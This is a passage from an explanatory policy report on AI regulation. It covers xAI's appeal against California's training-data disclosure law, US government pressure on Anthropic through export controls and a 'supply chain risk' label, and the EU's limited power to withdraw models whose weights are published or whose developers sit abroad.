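xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and the constitutional questions will remain open whoever wins it. Meanwhile the duty applies, and xAI has posted a summary that names only broad groups of data.

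The ruling could still affect many laws besides AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for similar laws across the US. If judges accept xAI's free-speech argument, companies could use it against SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The trade-secret claim threatens SB 53 less, because that law lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California, arguing that courts should be lenient towards laws that give consumers accurate information about products.

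California's lawyers stress that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to reveal. But if the state accepts vaguer summaries to make the law easier to defend in court, customers such as a note-taker company will learn less from them. Detailed disclosure to a regulator under confidentiality, as in the EU's technical file, avoids much of the trade-secret problem but also keeps the details from customers.

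### When a government acts without a published rule

The US federal government has shown it can act far faster than the EU or California. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article describes both episodes and calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

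Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, which is less time than a developer in an ordinary EU case would have just to answer the preliminary findings (at least 21 days). The American action shows that governments can act against a leading developer, at least one based in their own territory.

The Anthropic case is weaker evidence for the kind of regulation this argument needs. Officials had published no safety standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, so another developer could not have learned from the case how to make its model comply. A product company could not have predicted that its supplier's model would disappear, or known what had improved when it came back. The EU's emergency power could remove a model just as abruptly, but the Commission would have to identify the rule the developer had apparently broken, and a court could review the decision.

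A separate dispute shows how such power can work against safeguards, by giving developers a reason to drop restrictions they expect to be punished for keeping. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision under one procurement law, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. LawAI warns in a commentary on the case that officials could threaten companies with this label to pressure them on many other matters.

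### Developers abroad and published weights

The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a base model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), including Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The powers are harder to use against a company with no offices, staff or bank accounts in Europe. It can ignore a letter from the Commission, which may struggle to collect a fine. Foreign developers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU, but the Act exempts those that release models under an open-source licence, unless the models carry systemic risk.

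The EU may also be unable to withdraw a model once its weights are published. For finished AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure to return the system to its maker, take it out of service or disable it. A developer can disable a hosted model in minutes by cutting off access. If it has published the weights, it can only delete its own download page and ask everyone else to delete their copies. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in wide use after Runway removed it, and no government order would have removed every copy.

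The effect of a withdrawal on law-abiding customers depends on where the model runs. If the Commission withdrew a hosted model, a medical note-taking app built on it would stop working that day, even if the fault had nothing to do with medical notes. If the app's maker ran an open model on its own servers, it could technically keep the app running, but it might get no more fixes from the model's developer.

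A common reply is that regulators still have leverage over the market, even if they cannot control the copies. This leverage is greatest for the largest models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weights model with 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or roughly fifteen AI chips with 192 gigabytes each. Few hospitals or small software companies own such equipment, so most would rent the model from a cloud provider, and a regulator can tell a cloud provider in Europe to stop offering it. Regulators have much less leverage over small models, which run on an ordinary laptop.

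Regulators can also put pressure on the sites that distribute models. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission was examining claims that Hugging Face gave access to tools for making sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of adults. If a large site removes a model, honest users will have more trouble finding it and may take the removal as a warning, but determined users will get it elsewhere.

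Popular consumer products also give regulators leverage over developers. ChatGPT now has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which brings it under the stricter part of the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply (The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026)). A developer with that many European customers has a great deal to lose by defying the EU, far more than one that gives its weights away and earns its money in China. Alibaba and Moonshot were still missing from the list of published training-data summaries in December.

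European companies that build on such models are easier to reach, because they have addresses, customers and contracts. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a note-taking application if its maker can't account for the base model. If enough buyers did this, a foreign developer that wanted European business customers would have a commercial reason to write the documents that the Commission could not force it to produce. But buyers would probably insist on this only if the applications had to meet firm legal duties, and the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk products. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact.
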